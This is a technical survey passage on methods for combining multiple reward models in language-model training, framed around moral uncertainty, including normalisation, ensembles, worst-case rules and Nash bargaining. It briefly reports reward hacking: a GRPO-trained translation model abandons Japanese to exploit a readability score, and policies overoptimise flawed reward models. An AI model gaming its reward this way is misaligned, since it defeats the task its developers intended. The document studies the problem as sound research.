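Suppose a developer trains one reward model on honesty and another on avoiding harm. Labellers agree 99 to 1 that a white lie is less honest than the truth, which gives a reward gap of ln 99, or about 4.6. They split only 60 to 40 on which of two pieces of medical advice would do less harm, which gives a gap of about 0.4. With equal weights, the white lie counts about eleven times as much in the sum as the difference in medical harm.

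*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a similar example. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to an obvious spelling error, and accurate health information to dangerous advice, so the two improvements get about the same score. In practice the gap between two responses' scores is even less meaningful, because most datasets contain only one label per pair and the model must infer agreement rates from similar pairs. If the labels on some kind of comparison never conflict, the training loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The size of the gap then depends on when the developer stops training and on whatever else limits the scores.

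When agreement is very high, raw scores can also differ widely between responses of almost equal quality. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare two responses that beat a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. A person would hardly notice the difference, but at a typical setting, training on the raw score multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about ten. Adding raw scores can also hide a failure. A response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness gets the same total as one that beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues avoid this by compressing each score before adding, so that improvements beyond a good reference count for little.

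Some developers ask labellers how strongly they prefer one response to another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) calls the usual ways of using these answers ad hoc. In one, the developer assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four levels of preference. By the formula above, this makes the strongest preference worth a gap of 2.9 and the weakest 0.6. The developer has chosen this ratio without asking anybody how much more the strongest preference matters.

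Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. This suggests the amounts carry real information about importance, although nobody actually paid. However, they do not provide an exchange rate between moral theories. Whitfill and Slocum treat the problem as measuring a single party's preferences, the developer's, and they divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which removes any real difference in how much labellers care. A labeller who regards lying as absolutely forbidden may also refuse to name a price.

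### When one reward has a larger spread

Training responds to differences between outputs, so adding 1,000 to all of a theory's scores changes nothing, while doubling their spread doubles the theory's influence. If two independent rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 10 and 1, their variances are 100 and 1, so the first contributes 99% of the variance of the sum. Weighting the rewards by credence does not necessarily correct this. With 10% credence in the first theory and 90% in the second, the weighted standard deviations are 1 and 0.9, and the first theory still contributes 55% of the variance.

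Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, does not correct it either. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of responses, and the program adds up the rewards for each one. To get a response's advantage, the program subtracts the group's average total from the response's total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Because the program normalises only after adding, the reward with the larger spread already dominates the total. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that if a reward is independent of the others, its correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. In the example with equal weights, this gives correlations of 0.995 and 0.10.

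A large spread can come from random noise rather than high stakes. Ichihara and colleagues simulated a choice among 50 slot machines, each giving three rewards that differed mainly in how noisy they were. GRPO learned the less noisy rewards slowly or not at all.

They also trained small language models to translate from English, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. They did not give readability a higher weight, but its scores varied more. A Llama model trained with GRPO to translate into Japanese learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One of its "translations" was an English paraphrase with a readability score of 0.99.

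### Normalising each reward separately

The remedy is to reverse the order of the two steps. The program subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation for each reward separately, within the group of responses to one prompt, and only then adds the results:

$$A_j=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{r_{i,j}-\text{mean}_i}{\text{sd}_i}$$

where $r_{i,j}$ is the score of response $j$ on reward $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight. This is variance normalisation, which the philosophers had proposed for moral theories. Ichihara and colleagues use equal weights. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, allow unequal ones and add a final normalisation across the whole training batch.

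Normalising each reward separately is meant to prevent a loss of information that occurs when GRPO adds the rewards up first. Suppose a response can earn one point for correctness and one for format, and the model writes two responses per question. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If they are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the better response earned both points. Separate normalisation gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case.

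| Task and model | Measure | Before training | Add, then normalise (GRPO) | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, Llama 3B (Ichihara and colleagues) | outputs not in Chinese | 14.7% | 68.7% | 5.6% |
| | a judge model prefers the output to the untrained model's | 50% | 33.2% | 71.7% |
| Calling software tools, Qwen2.5 1.5B (Liu and colleagues) | average accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
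| | correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME competition maths, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B (Liu and colleagues) | accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | answers over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |

The translation result is dramatic partly because the readability score had an exploitable flaw. When Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for output in the wrong language, the GRPO figure fell to 1.2%. But a developer has to notice the flaw before adding such a penalty. The gains in the other experiments are smaller, and GRPO was slightly ahead on some maths benchmarks. Other researchers have also adopted the method. *Decomposer* (2026), for example, uses it to train a model to turn symbolic music into programs, and gives the same reason, that a high-variance reward can dominate whatever its weight.

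Separate normalisation passes the rescaling test. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying any reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. Separate normalisation also doesn't give a veto to a theory with 1% of the weight. But the result is still a weighted sum, so a majority can dominate. If the responses in a group fall into two kinds, then, as in any normalised choice between two options, the theory with more than half of the weight determines which kind ranks higher, even if it is nearly indifferent and the other theory has a great deal at stake.

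Normalising within each group also removes differences in stakes between prompts. A theory that treats one question as momentous and another as trivial gets the same influence over both. A single very bad response can also reduce a theory's influence over the choice between the others. If three responses score 1, 2 and 3 on some theory, the gap between best and worst is 2.4 standard deviations. Adding a fourth response that scores −20 cuts that gap to 0.2, so the theory has much less influence over the choice between the first three. The grant-maker's rat proposal had the same effect, but here the language model produces the distracting option itself. Ichihara and colleagues tried dividing by a fixed spread, estimated beforehand from a separate dataset. This also prevented the exploitation, and it would let a theory keep more influence over prompts where it has more at stake. They caution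 that the spread differs between datasets, which can make training unstable.

### Weights that do not do what they say

Influence should also rise roughly in proportion to credence, but weighting rewards by credence may not achieve this. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under a length limit, which is much easier to satisfy. They held the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The first two reductions hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit on AIME problems, with or without separate normalisation. The rate clearly increased only at 0.25. If these weights were credences, halving the credence in a theory would have made almost no difference to its influence.

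They solved this by giving the length reward only to correct answers. With separate normalisation, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changes in the length weight then had more predictable effects. In the moral case, the equivalent would be a reward that counts welfare only when no rule has been broken. That is reasonable if the developer knows which consideration comes first, but a developer who is unsure which moral theory is correct doesn't know that.

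Lu and Jiang measured how much objectives interfere with each other when all the rewards range from 0 to 1. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. The model ended at 53.5% accuracy when trained for accuracy alone, but at 35.9% when trained for the sum of all three rewards, although the two versions had been close early on. In 19 of 30 runs across three models and ten training methods, accuracy fell from its peak while another objective improved. In a summarisation task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 4, becoming more faithful to the article but covering almost none of it.

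Part of the explanation is a simple relation. For a small training step, an objective improves if its reward has a positive covariance with the total score, meaning that responses with higher totals also tend to do better on that objective. For a weighted sum with weights $\lambda_j$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)=\sum_j \lambda_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j).$$

Suppose accuracy has a variance of 0.04 and a covariance of −0.03 with each of two other rewards. At equal weights, the variance and the two covariances add up to a negative number, so training reduces accuracy even though accuracy is one of the rewards. Accuracy would need more than 43% of the weight to improve. The covariances also change as the model changes, so weights that work at the start may fail later.

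This explanation fits an instruction-following task, where helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on 42% of prompts and ended training slightly lower than it started. It doesn't explain the maths result, where negative covariances were rare. Adding rewards also doesn't always cause crowding out. Of the 19 cases, 18 involved two Qwen2.5 models, while most methods improved all three objectives on a newer Qwen3 model. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

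One of the methods Lu and Jiang tested, Nash-MTL, chooses each training update by a Nash bargain among the objectives. On the Qwen2.5 models, accuracy still fell by at least 10 percentage points from its peak. Evidently, dividing each update fairly does not guarantee a fair result after hundreds of updates. Lu and Jiang's own method raises an objective's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. With the highest target they tried for accuracy, final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5% and conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. By then accuracy had 74% of the weight, because its covariance never reached the target the researchers had set.

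Other methods also change the weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports better trade-offs than with fixed weights, but limited gains on two models that always lost accuracy when their answers got shorter. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) extends GDPO by adjusting the weights according to how close the model is to satisfying each reward. This looks a little like bargaining, since the Nash solution also gives a theory less weight the more it has gained, but to count as bargaining, the method would have to start from credences and measure gains from a disagreement point.

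### Finding the trade-offs without choosing one

Multi-objective reinforcement learning postpones the choice of weights by looking for all the efficient policies, meaning those that make the best available trade-offs between the rewards. A simple approach is to train one policy for each of many weightings. If the developer can randomise between policies, every efficient policy is optimal under some weighting, as with lotteries between options. But training a large language model hundreds of times is expensive, so *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) looks for a small portfolio of policies that covers the weightings well.

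Changing the weights may make little difference when the rewards rarely conflict. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) finds that two reward models for dialogue systematically disagreed, so improving one objective usually worsened the other. But for a pair of summarisation rewards that barely conflicted, a method meant to produce a range of trade-offs gave nearly identical responses at every weighting. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) tests whether developers can predict this before training by checking how often two objectives favour different responses in the same pair and how closely their scores correlate. The same checks could show which moral theories conflict in practice and which differ only in their reasons.

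Ecoffet and Lehman object that when theories conflict, a developer can't tell from the set of efficient policies which one to deploy. The set doesn't depend on credence, so it is the same whether she has 50% credence in each of two theories or 99% in one. She could still use it as the input to a bargain. The set includes the policy that scores highest under each theory, so she could calculate the expected scores of a proportional lottery among those policies, use those scores as the disagreement point, and deploy the policy with the highest Nash product. The calculation would take almost no time compared with the training. The bargain would also cover the system's behaviour as a whole, which avoids some of the problems of bargaining over one question at a time.

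### Weights that depend on the prompt or the user

Fixed weights seem too rigid for a system that answers many kinds of questions. Safety should count heavily for a question about explosives and very little for one about algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that scores responses on 19 objectives, including honesty, safety and verbosity. A small additional network, the gate, uses the prompt to set weights for the objectives that sum to one. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the model scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for a conventional reward model of the same size and 89.3 for one about forty times as large.

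The gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so for any one prompt the reward is an ordinary weighted average with the same weights for every response. This does not amount to bargaining, because the weights in a Nash bargain change with the options available. Multiplying one objective's scores by ten can change which response gets the highest reward, unless the developer retrains the gate to compensate.

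Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate with the Bradley–Terry method on ten datasets of pairwise choices, so it learns the weights that best predict the labellers' choices. If most labellers always side with one theory on some kind of question, the gate learns to give the other theory little or no weight there. The benchmark score does not penalise this, since it also measures agreement with a preferred answer. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) applies a similar gate to several specialised models and also learns it from preference data. In principle, a developer could train a gate to imitate bargains by computing the Nash weights for many sample prompts and using them as targets. But she would already need a bargaining procedure to do this, and the gate would only make it faster.

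Other systems let someone set the weights after training. The simplest way is to state them in the prompt, although *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results can depend on the wording. It also describes several methods that feed the weights into the model's internal parameters instead. *MATO* (2026) starts from weights supplied by the user and adjusts them while the model is writing its response. Letting users set the weights is convenient for preferences about style. For moral theories, however, credences were supposed to determine the weights, and a user who dislikes a theory can instead set its weight to zero.

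## Combining reward models by worst case, disagreement or product

Besides adding scores, a developer can combine reward models by using the lowest score, subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagree, or multiplying the scores. Most published tests of the first two rules come from research on a different problem, in which a developer trains several copies of a reward model for the same target. When those copies disagree about a response, at least one of them is wrong. Reward models for different moral theories can disagree without any of them being wrong, since a kind lie may be harmless and still dishonest. It makes sense to avoid a response that a reward model may have misjudged, but whether to avoid one because moral theories disagree about it is a separate question.

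### Copies trained for one target

A system trained for long enough on a single reward model tends to find outputs that the model overrates, and its real quality falls while its score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether an ensemble prevents it. They combined the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of $k$ reward models in three ways:

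$$\text{mean: } \bar R=\frac1k\sum_i R_i \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i R_i \qquad \text{penalised mean: } \bar R-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2$$

The penalised mean is the mean score minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores, where the developer chooses $\lambda$. If one copy overrates a response, the mean and the penalty both rise, but the lowest score doesn't change.

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used their combined score to steer a language model with 1.4 billion parameters.

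In one set of tests, the language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and the program returned the one with the highest score. The ensembles improved final quality by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when labels were noisy. The worst case and the penalised mean never overoptimised in these tests, but the plain mean did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient twenty times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

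Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using labels from people. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. In a summarisation task at the largest size, the highest-scoring summary beat an ordinary output of the same language model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. The rule for combining the scores made little difference, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the worst case was generally inferior. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, also found that subtracting a multiple of the standard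 deviation from the mean did about as well as using the mean alone.

None of the combination rules caught errors that all the reward models shared. For example, in one set of human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were formatted as lists. After training on the ensemble, about half of the system's answers were lists.

This last result also applies to reward models for different moral theories, which will often start from the same pretrained model. If they all overrate lists, no way of combining their scores will reveal the error. The protection against individual errors mostly doesn't apply, because with one reward model per theory, no other model checks the honesty model's judgements of honesty. A developer who wants both kinds of protection could train several copies for each theory, combine the copies cautiously, and then use a different rule to combine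 the theories.

Comparing copies of the same reward model would also show how much of the disagreement between models is moral. Eisenstein and colleagues found that two reward models with separate pretraining gave the top score to different responses out of 16 more than half the time, even though they were trained on the same preference data. If an honesty model and a harm model disagree that often, the cause may be only their random seeds.

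### One formula for the three rules

For some time, researchers chose among these rules by trying them out. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one principle. They treat the reward for a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p$ over its possible values, and imagine an adversary who replaces $p$ with a distribution $Q$ that makes the expected reward as low as possible. The adversary pays for the change. The cost is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far $Q$ is from $p$. The reward that survives this attack is

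$$\tilde r=\min_Q\bigl\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\bigr\}=-\beta\log \mathbb E_p\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr].$$

The adversary does best by multiplying each probability by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and rescaling, which moves weight towards the low rewards. As $\beta$ grows, the penalty for changing the probabilities dominates and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty vanishes, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest reward, and $\tilde r$ approaches the worst case. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula is exactly $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the penalised mean with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

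Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same $\beta$ as the penalty coefficient for moving away from the starting model, so that the developer doesn't have to tune $\lambda$. This default may need more work, because at the coefficient of 0.01 that suited Coste and colleagues' cautious rules, it gives $\lambda=50$, while they preferred 0.5 when picking the best of many responses. Hahami and colleagues allow the two coefficients to differ. They also warn that with five reward models, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

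### The same rules applied to moral theories

The mean weights copies of one model equally because there is no reason to trust one copy more than another. If the weights are credences instead, the mean is the same as MEC. The other two rules have new problems.

Suppose model 1 scores option A at 2 and option B at 0, while model 2 scores A at 0 and B at 1. The lowest score is 0 for both options. If we add 5 to all of model 2's scores, the lowest scores are 2 for A and 0 for B, so A wins. If we subtract 5 instead, they are −5 and −4, so B wins. Neither change affects model 2's ranking or the gap between its scores, but whichever model has the lower scores determines the winner. The penalised mean with $\lambda=0.5$ picks the same winners, because moving one model's scores away from the other's changes the variance.

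A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons fits the data equally well if any constant is added to all its scores for a given prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this makes the minimum and median across models meaningless, so they trained their models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026), the program subtracts a different average for each prompt before taking the minimum over models trained on separate parts of the data.

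Either correction gives the scores a shared zero, roughly the value of a typical response to the prompt. For moral theories, that typical response works as a disagreement point, because the rule selects the option whose smallest gain over that response is largest. But neither correction removes differences in scale. If model 1's centred scores are 1 for A and −1 for B, and model 2's are −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, A wins because its lowest score is −0.5 and B's is −1. Multiplying model 2's scores by ten reduces A's lowest score to −5, so B wins.

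More seriously, the variance penalty can select a Pareto-dominated option. For example, with two theories, one option might score (1, 1) and another (1, 3). The second option is better for one theory and no worse for the other. Its mean is 2 and its variance is 1, so with $\lambda=1.5$ its penalised mean is 0.5. The first option has no variance and keeps its score of 1, so the rule selects it. This can happen at any positive $\lambda$. If one theory's score stays fixed and the other's rises by $g$ from the same level, the mean increases by $g/2$ and the penalty by $\lambda g^2/4$, so the improvement lowers the penalised mean once $g$ exceeds $2/\lambda$.

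This penalty can be reasonable for copies of one model, because a score of 3 where the other copy gives 1 may well be a mistake. Between theories, it can lower an option's value because one theory rates the option very highly. This fault comes from treating the scores as normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues point out that the penalised mean can fall below every score in the ensemble, as it does here. Their full formula rises whenever any score rises, and at the matching $\beta$ of 1/3 it gives the second option 1.23 and the first 1.

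The worst case is the maximin rule again, so it ignores credence. The full formula has a place for credence, because nothing in the derivation requires equal probabilities. With credences $p_i$ it becomes

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\sum_i p_i\,e^{-r_i/\beta}.$$

The adversary now shifts the designer's credences towards whichever theories score an option low, and incurs a penalty for doing so. In the earlier example, T1 scores the options A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0.75, and T2 scores them at 0, 1 and 0.4. With credences of 70% in T1 and 30% in T2, this rule selects the compromise C for any $\beta$ below about 1.8. With credences of 99% and 1%, it selects C only for $\beta$ below about 0.17. Setting $\beta=1$ therefore gives a theory with 30% credence some protection without giving a theory with 1% a veto.

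The adversarial rule is far more vulnerable than MEC to domination by stakes. Under MEC, Doug's 1% credence in absolutism ruled out his life-saving lie only if the absolutist score was below about −989. With $\beta=1$, the adversarial formula rules it out at about −4.6. Because the exponential grows so quickly, even a theory with a credence of one in a billion can rule out the lie with a score of about −21. Very high scores cannot dominate like this, so the rule favours theories that describe their stakes as losses.

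### Training for the worst-off group

Some researchers have designed rules for combining reward models when people's values really differ. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) observe in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model trained on everyone's labels mostly learns the majority's preferences. When one group outnumbered another ten to one in their data, the model correctly predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

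The method trains a separate reward model for each group without knowing in advance who belongs to which. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and updating the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

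In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while training with the worst-off rule produced positive, short ones. Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model for two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. GPT-4 then compared the model's answers to 50 prompts before and after this training.

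| Training | Win rate, group A | Win rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off rule, two reward models | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, A outnumbers B 2 to 1 | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, A outnumbers B 10 to 1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The large gaps in the lower rows are weaker evidence than they seem, because the fair comparison is with the second row. The two reward models learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group, as that row's baseline did. With 50 prompts, the difference from the second row could be chance. All the baselines used one reward model, so the test does not show whether the worst-off rule did better than adding up two separate reward models would have.

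Chakraborty and colleagues take the minimum over each group's average reward, whereas Coste and colleagues take it for each response. Suppose one response gives one moral theory 10 points and takes 1 point from another, and a response to a different prompt does the reverse. Taking the minimum for each response favors neutral answers that score zero, because each of these responses leaves one theory worse off. Taking the minimum of the averages accepts both responses, because each theory gains 9 points in total. Averages therefore allow something like the vote trading in Newberry and Ord's parliament, without any negotiation.

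The objective includes neither credence nor group size, so a theory with 1% credence counts as much as one with 99%. It also has no explicit disagreement point. Each reward model's zero serves as one instead, so an arbitrary constant can decide which group counts as the worst off. A developer could fix this by subtracting from each group's reward the starting model's average reward under the same reward model. This would cancel the constants but not differences in scale.

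*MPO* (2025) shows that the worst-off rule is a weighted sum in which an adversary picks the weights, because the lowest of several rewards equals the lowest weighted average of them. *Which Preferences to Train On?* also uses an adversary. It takes models that accept a weighting of the objectives as an input, trains them on the weightings they handle worst, and proves that this can favour a different policy from training for good results on average. An unrestricted adversary ignores credences. Penalising it for departing from them, as in the formula of Hahami and colleagues, would give the credences some influence again.

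Group size can still affect the result through the data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that the worst-off rule works less well for a minority group as the group's share of the annotations shrinks, presumably because the group's reward model has less training data. The paper proposes letting the groups' reward models share what they learn about responses in general. A moral theory with few labelled examples would have the same problem, regardless of its credence.

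More recent comparisons suggest that optimising the minimum may not be the best way to raise it. *APPA* (2026) trained models to match the survey answers of different demographic groups, combining the groups' rewards by the minimum, the average or an adaptive rule. The minimum rule treated the groups fairly equally, but its worst-served group consistently did worse than under the adaptive rule. One possible reason is that the minimum uses only one group's score at a time and discards the information in the others. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) likewise favours adaptive weights. These depend on how well training has served each group so far, so credence would have to be added separately. The paper tested one small model on multiple-choice questions, and cautions that its dataset may make agreement between groups relatively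 easy.

### Between the average and the minimum

A softer rule gives the lowest score the most weight without ignoring the rest. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), which scores responses on separate principles, lists several such options. One is a soft minimum whose temperature controls how closely it follows the true minimum. Another uses a low quantile of the scores. Both should produce less timid behaviour than the strict worst case.

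The exact formula for a soft minimum matters. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) defines a soft maximum as an average in which each objective's score $J_i$ has a weight proportional to $e^{\alpha J_i}$, and describes a matching soft minimum. Reversing the sign gives weights proportional to $e^{-\alpha J_i}$. With $\alpha=2$, an option that scores (1, 1.5) gets 1.13, and one that scores (1, 3) gets 1.04. Raising the second score reduces its weight so much that the average falls, so the rule selects a Pareto-dominated option, much as the variance penalty does. The logarithmic formula of Hahami and colleagues is also a soft minimum, but it avoids this problem.

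*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) connects the average, the product and the minimum in one family. It was designed for teams of agents, but it can equally be used for theories. With credences added as weights, training maximises

$$\sum_i p_i\,U_\alpha(\nu+J_i),\qquad U_\alpha(x)=\frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},\quad U_1(x)=\log x,$$

where $J_i$ is the expected total score on theory $i$ and $\nu$ is a constant that keeps the terms positive. At $\alpha=0$ this is the weighted average, at $\alpha=1$ it is the logarithm of a Nash product, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the minimum and the credences stop mattering. *Projection Optimization* (2025) works with a similar family for language models. It also keeps the weights of the objectives separate from the degree of fairness, so a designer could set the weights to her credences and choose the fairness independently.

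Only $\alpha=1$ can pass the rescaling test, because the rule then uses the logarithm of each score, and multiplying a score by ten only adds a constant to its logarithm. Whether it passes also depends on $\nu$, which sets every theory's disagreement point at $-\nu$. With $\nu=1$ and credences of 70% and 30%, the rule selects C over A by 0.49 to 0.485, but dividing T2's scores by ten makes it select A. To prevent this, the designer has to give each theory its own $\nu$ and rescale it along with that theory's scores.

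### Products of gains

A developer can train on a Nash product by maximising $\sum_i p_i\log(J_i-d_i)$, where $d_i$ is the disagreement score. She does this by training on a weighted sum and repeatedly resetting each weight to the credence $p_i$ divided by the current gain $J_i-d_i$. The starting model's scores are a natural disagreement point, since that is the model she would have without training. But this makes every gain zero at the start, and so every weight infinite, so she needs to add a small constant to the gains or run a few steps of ordinary training first.

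The developer must also decide whether to multiply expected scores or the scores of individual responses. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards, and looks for the lottery over options that maximises the product of the agents' expected utilities, with zero as the disagreement point and equal power for every agent. Maximising a product of expected scores can favour a policy that sides with one theory half the time and with another the rest. If the developer instead rewards each response with $\sum_i p_i\log(r_i-d_i)$, where $r_i$ is the response's score under theory $i$, every response has to score above $d_i$ for each theory. This suits someone who objects to settling moral conflicts by lottery, but it rules out trades in which a theory loses on one prompt and gains on another.

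*FedHV* (2026), which trains models across many devices, maximises the logarithm of a product of gains over a reference point. It warns that theorems about Nash bargains over the whole set of reachable results do not apply to neural networks, because that set is generally not convex. It can establish only that, once training has nearly settled, no small change to the network would increase the logarithm by much. A larger change might still lead to a much better bargain.

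### Bargaining over each training step

*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) applies the Nash solution to training steps. Each task has a gradient $g_i$, the direction of parameter change that improves that task fastest. For a small update $\Delta\theta$, the task's gain is $g_i^{\top}\Delta\theta$. The paper's method, Nash-MTL, chooses the update of a given length that maximises the product of these gains. The disagreement point is no update, which gives every task a gain of zero.

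Navon and colleagues treat the tasks equally. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) adds weights that sum to one, and credences could take their place:

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_i p_i\log\bigl(g_i^{\top}\Delta\theta\bigr).$$

Multiplying one theory's rewards by ten lengthens its gradient but does not change the update, so the method passes the rescaling test. But a theory's influence grows more slowly than its credence. If two theories' gradients are perpendicular, the best update moves along each by a distance proportional to the square root of that theory's credence, $\sqrt{p_i}$. A theory with 1% credence therefore moves the model about a tenth as far in its direction as a theory with 99% does.

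Because every gain must be positive, each step has to benefit every theory. Even a theory with 1% credence can block a step that is slightly worse by its standards, since the loss can't be offset later. Bargaining ends when no step would benefit all the theories. The result can therefore depend heavily on the starting model, and a theory that the starting model already serves well loses little when a step is blocked.

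*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) uses the same idea to combine specialised parts of a language model, with each part's parameter changes replacing the gradients. In principle, a developer could fine-tune one model per moral theory and merge the models this way.

The guarantee that no objective gets worse in a step holds only for very small steps and exact gradients, and it did not prevent the fall in accuracy that Lu and Jiang saw on their Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, Nash-MTL improved accuracy, clarity and conciseness together. The plain sum was the only method under which one objective declined as others improved, with accuracy ending 20 percentage points below its peak. Lu and Jiang also tested a smooth version of the Tchebycheff rule, which concentrates on the objective furthest from its ideal value and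 so resembles a soft minimum. On the smaller Qwen2.5 base model, it had one of the highest final accuracies, about 44%, but its answers were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's own method, which reached 42%.

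## Subagents that vote on an agent's actions

A developer can train a separate subagent for each moral theory and have the subagents vote on each of the agent's actions, instead of merging the theories' scores into one reward. Ecoffet and Lehman built two such voting systems and tested them in small simulated worlds based on the trolley problem. They designed the systems for theories whose scores have no common unit. If some of the theories share a unit, the developer first uses MEC to merge those into one.

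Philosophers usually imagine a theory scoring whole outcomes, whereas a trained agent takes many small steps, such as moving one square to the left, that matter mainly because of what they lead to. Each subagent therefore learns a value function, which estimates the total score its theory will give to everything that follows from an action:

$$Q_i(s,a)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma_i^t\,CW_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Bigr]$$

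Here the agent starts in state $s$, takes action $a$ and then follows the policy that the voting produces, not the one theory $i$ would have chosen. The rate at which theory $i$ discounts the future is $\gamma_i$.

The designer supplies the credences, either from her own beliefs or from a survey of stakeholders, and they stay fixed while the agent acts. Ecoffet and Lehman train the neural networks with many combinations of credences as input, so the designer can change them later without retraining.

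### Equal budgets, scaled by credence

Both systems follow a principle that Ecoffet and Lehman call proportional say, which holds that a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the scale of its scores. Every theory gets the same voting budget, and the same rule determines how much of it a vote uses. The program then multiplies each theory's votes by its credence.

Multiplying the votes by credence, rather than the budgets, prevents a theory from gaining influence when it is split into similar versions. Suppose instead that credence sets the budgets, with 0.4 for deontology, which judges actions by rules, and 0.6 for utilitarianism, and that a vote of size $v$ uses $v^2$ of a theory's budget. The largest possible votes are √0.4 ≈ 0.63 and √0.6 ≈ 0.77, so utilitarianism wins. If the designer then distinguishes two slightly different versions of deontology and gives each a budget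 of 0.2, they can cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 between them, and deontology wins, even though the two versions agree about the case at hand.

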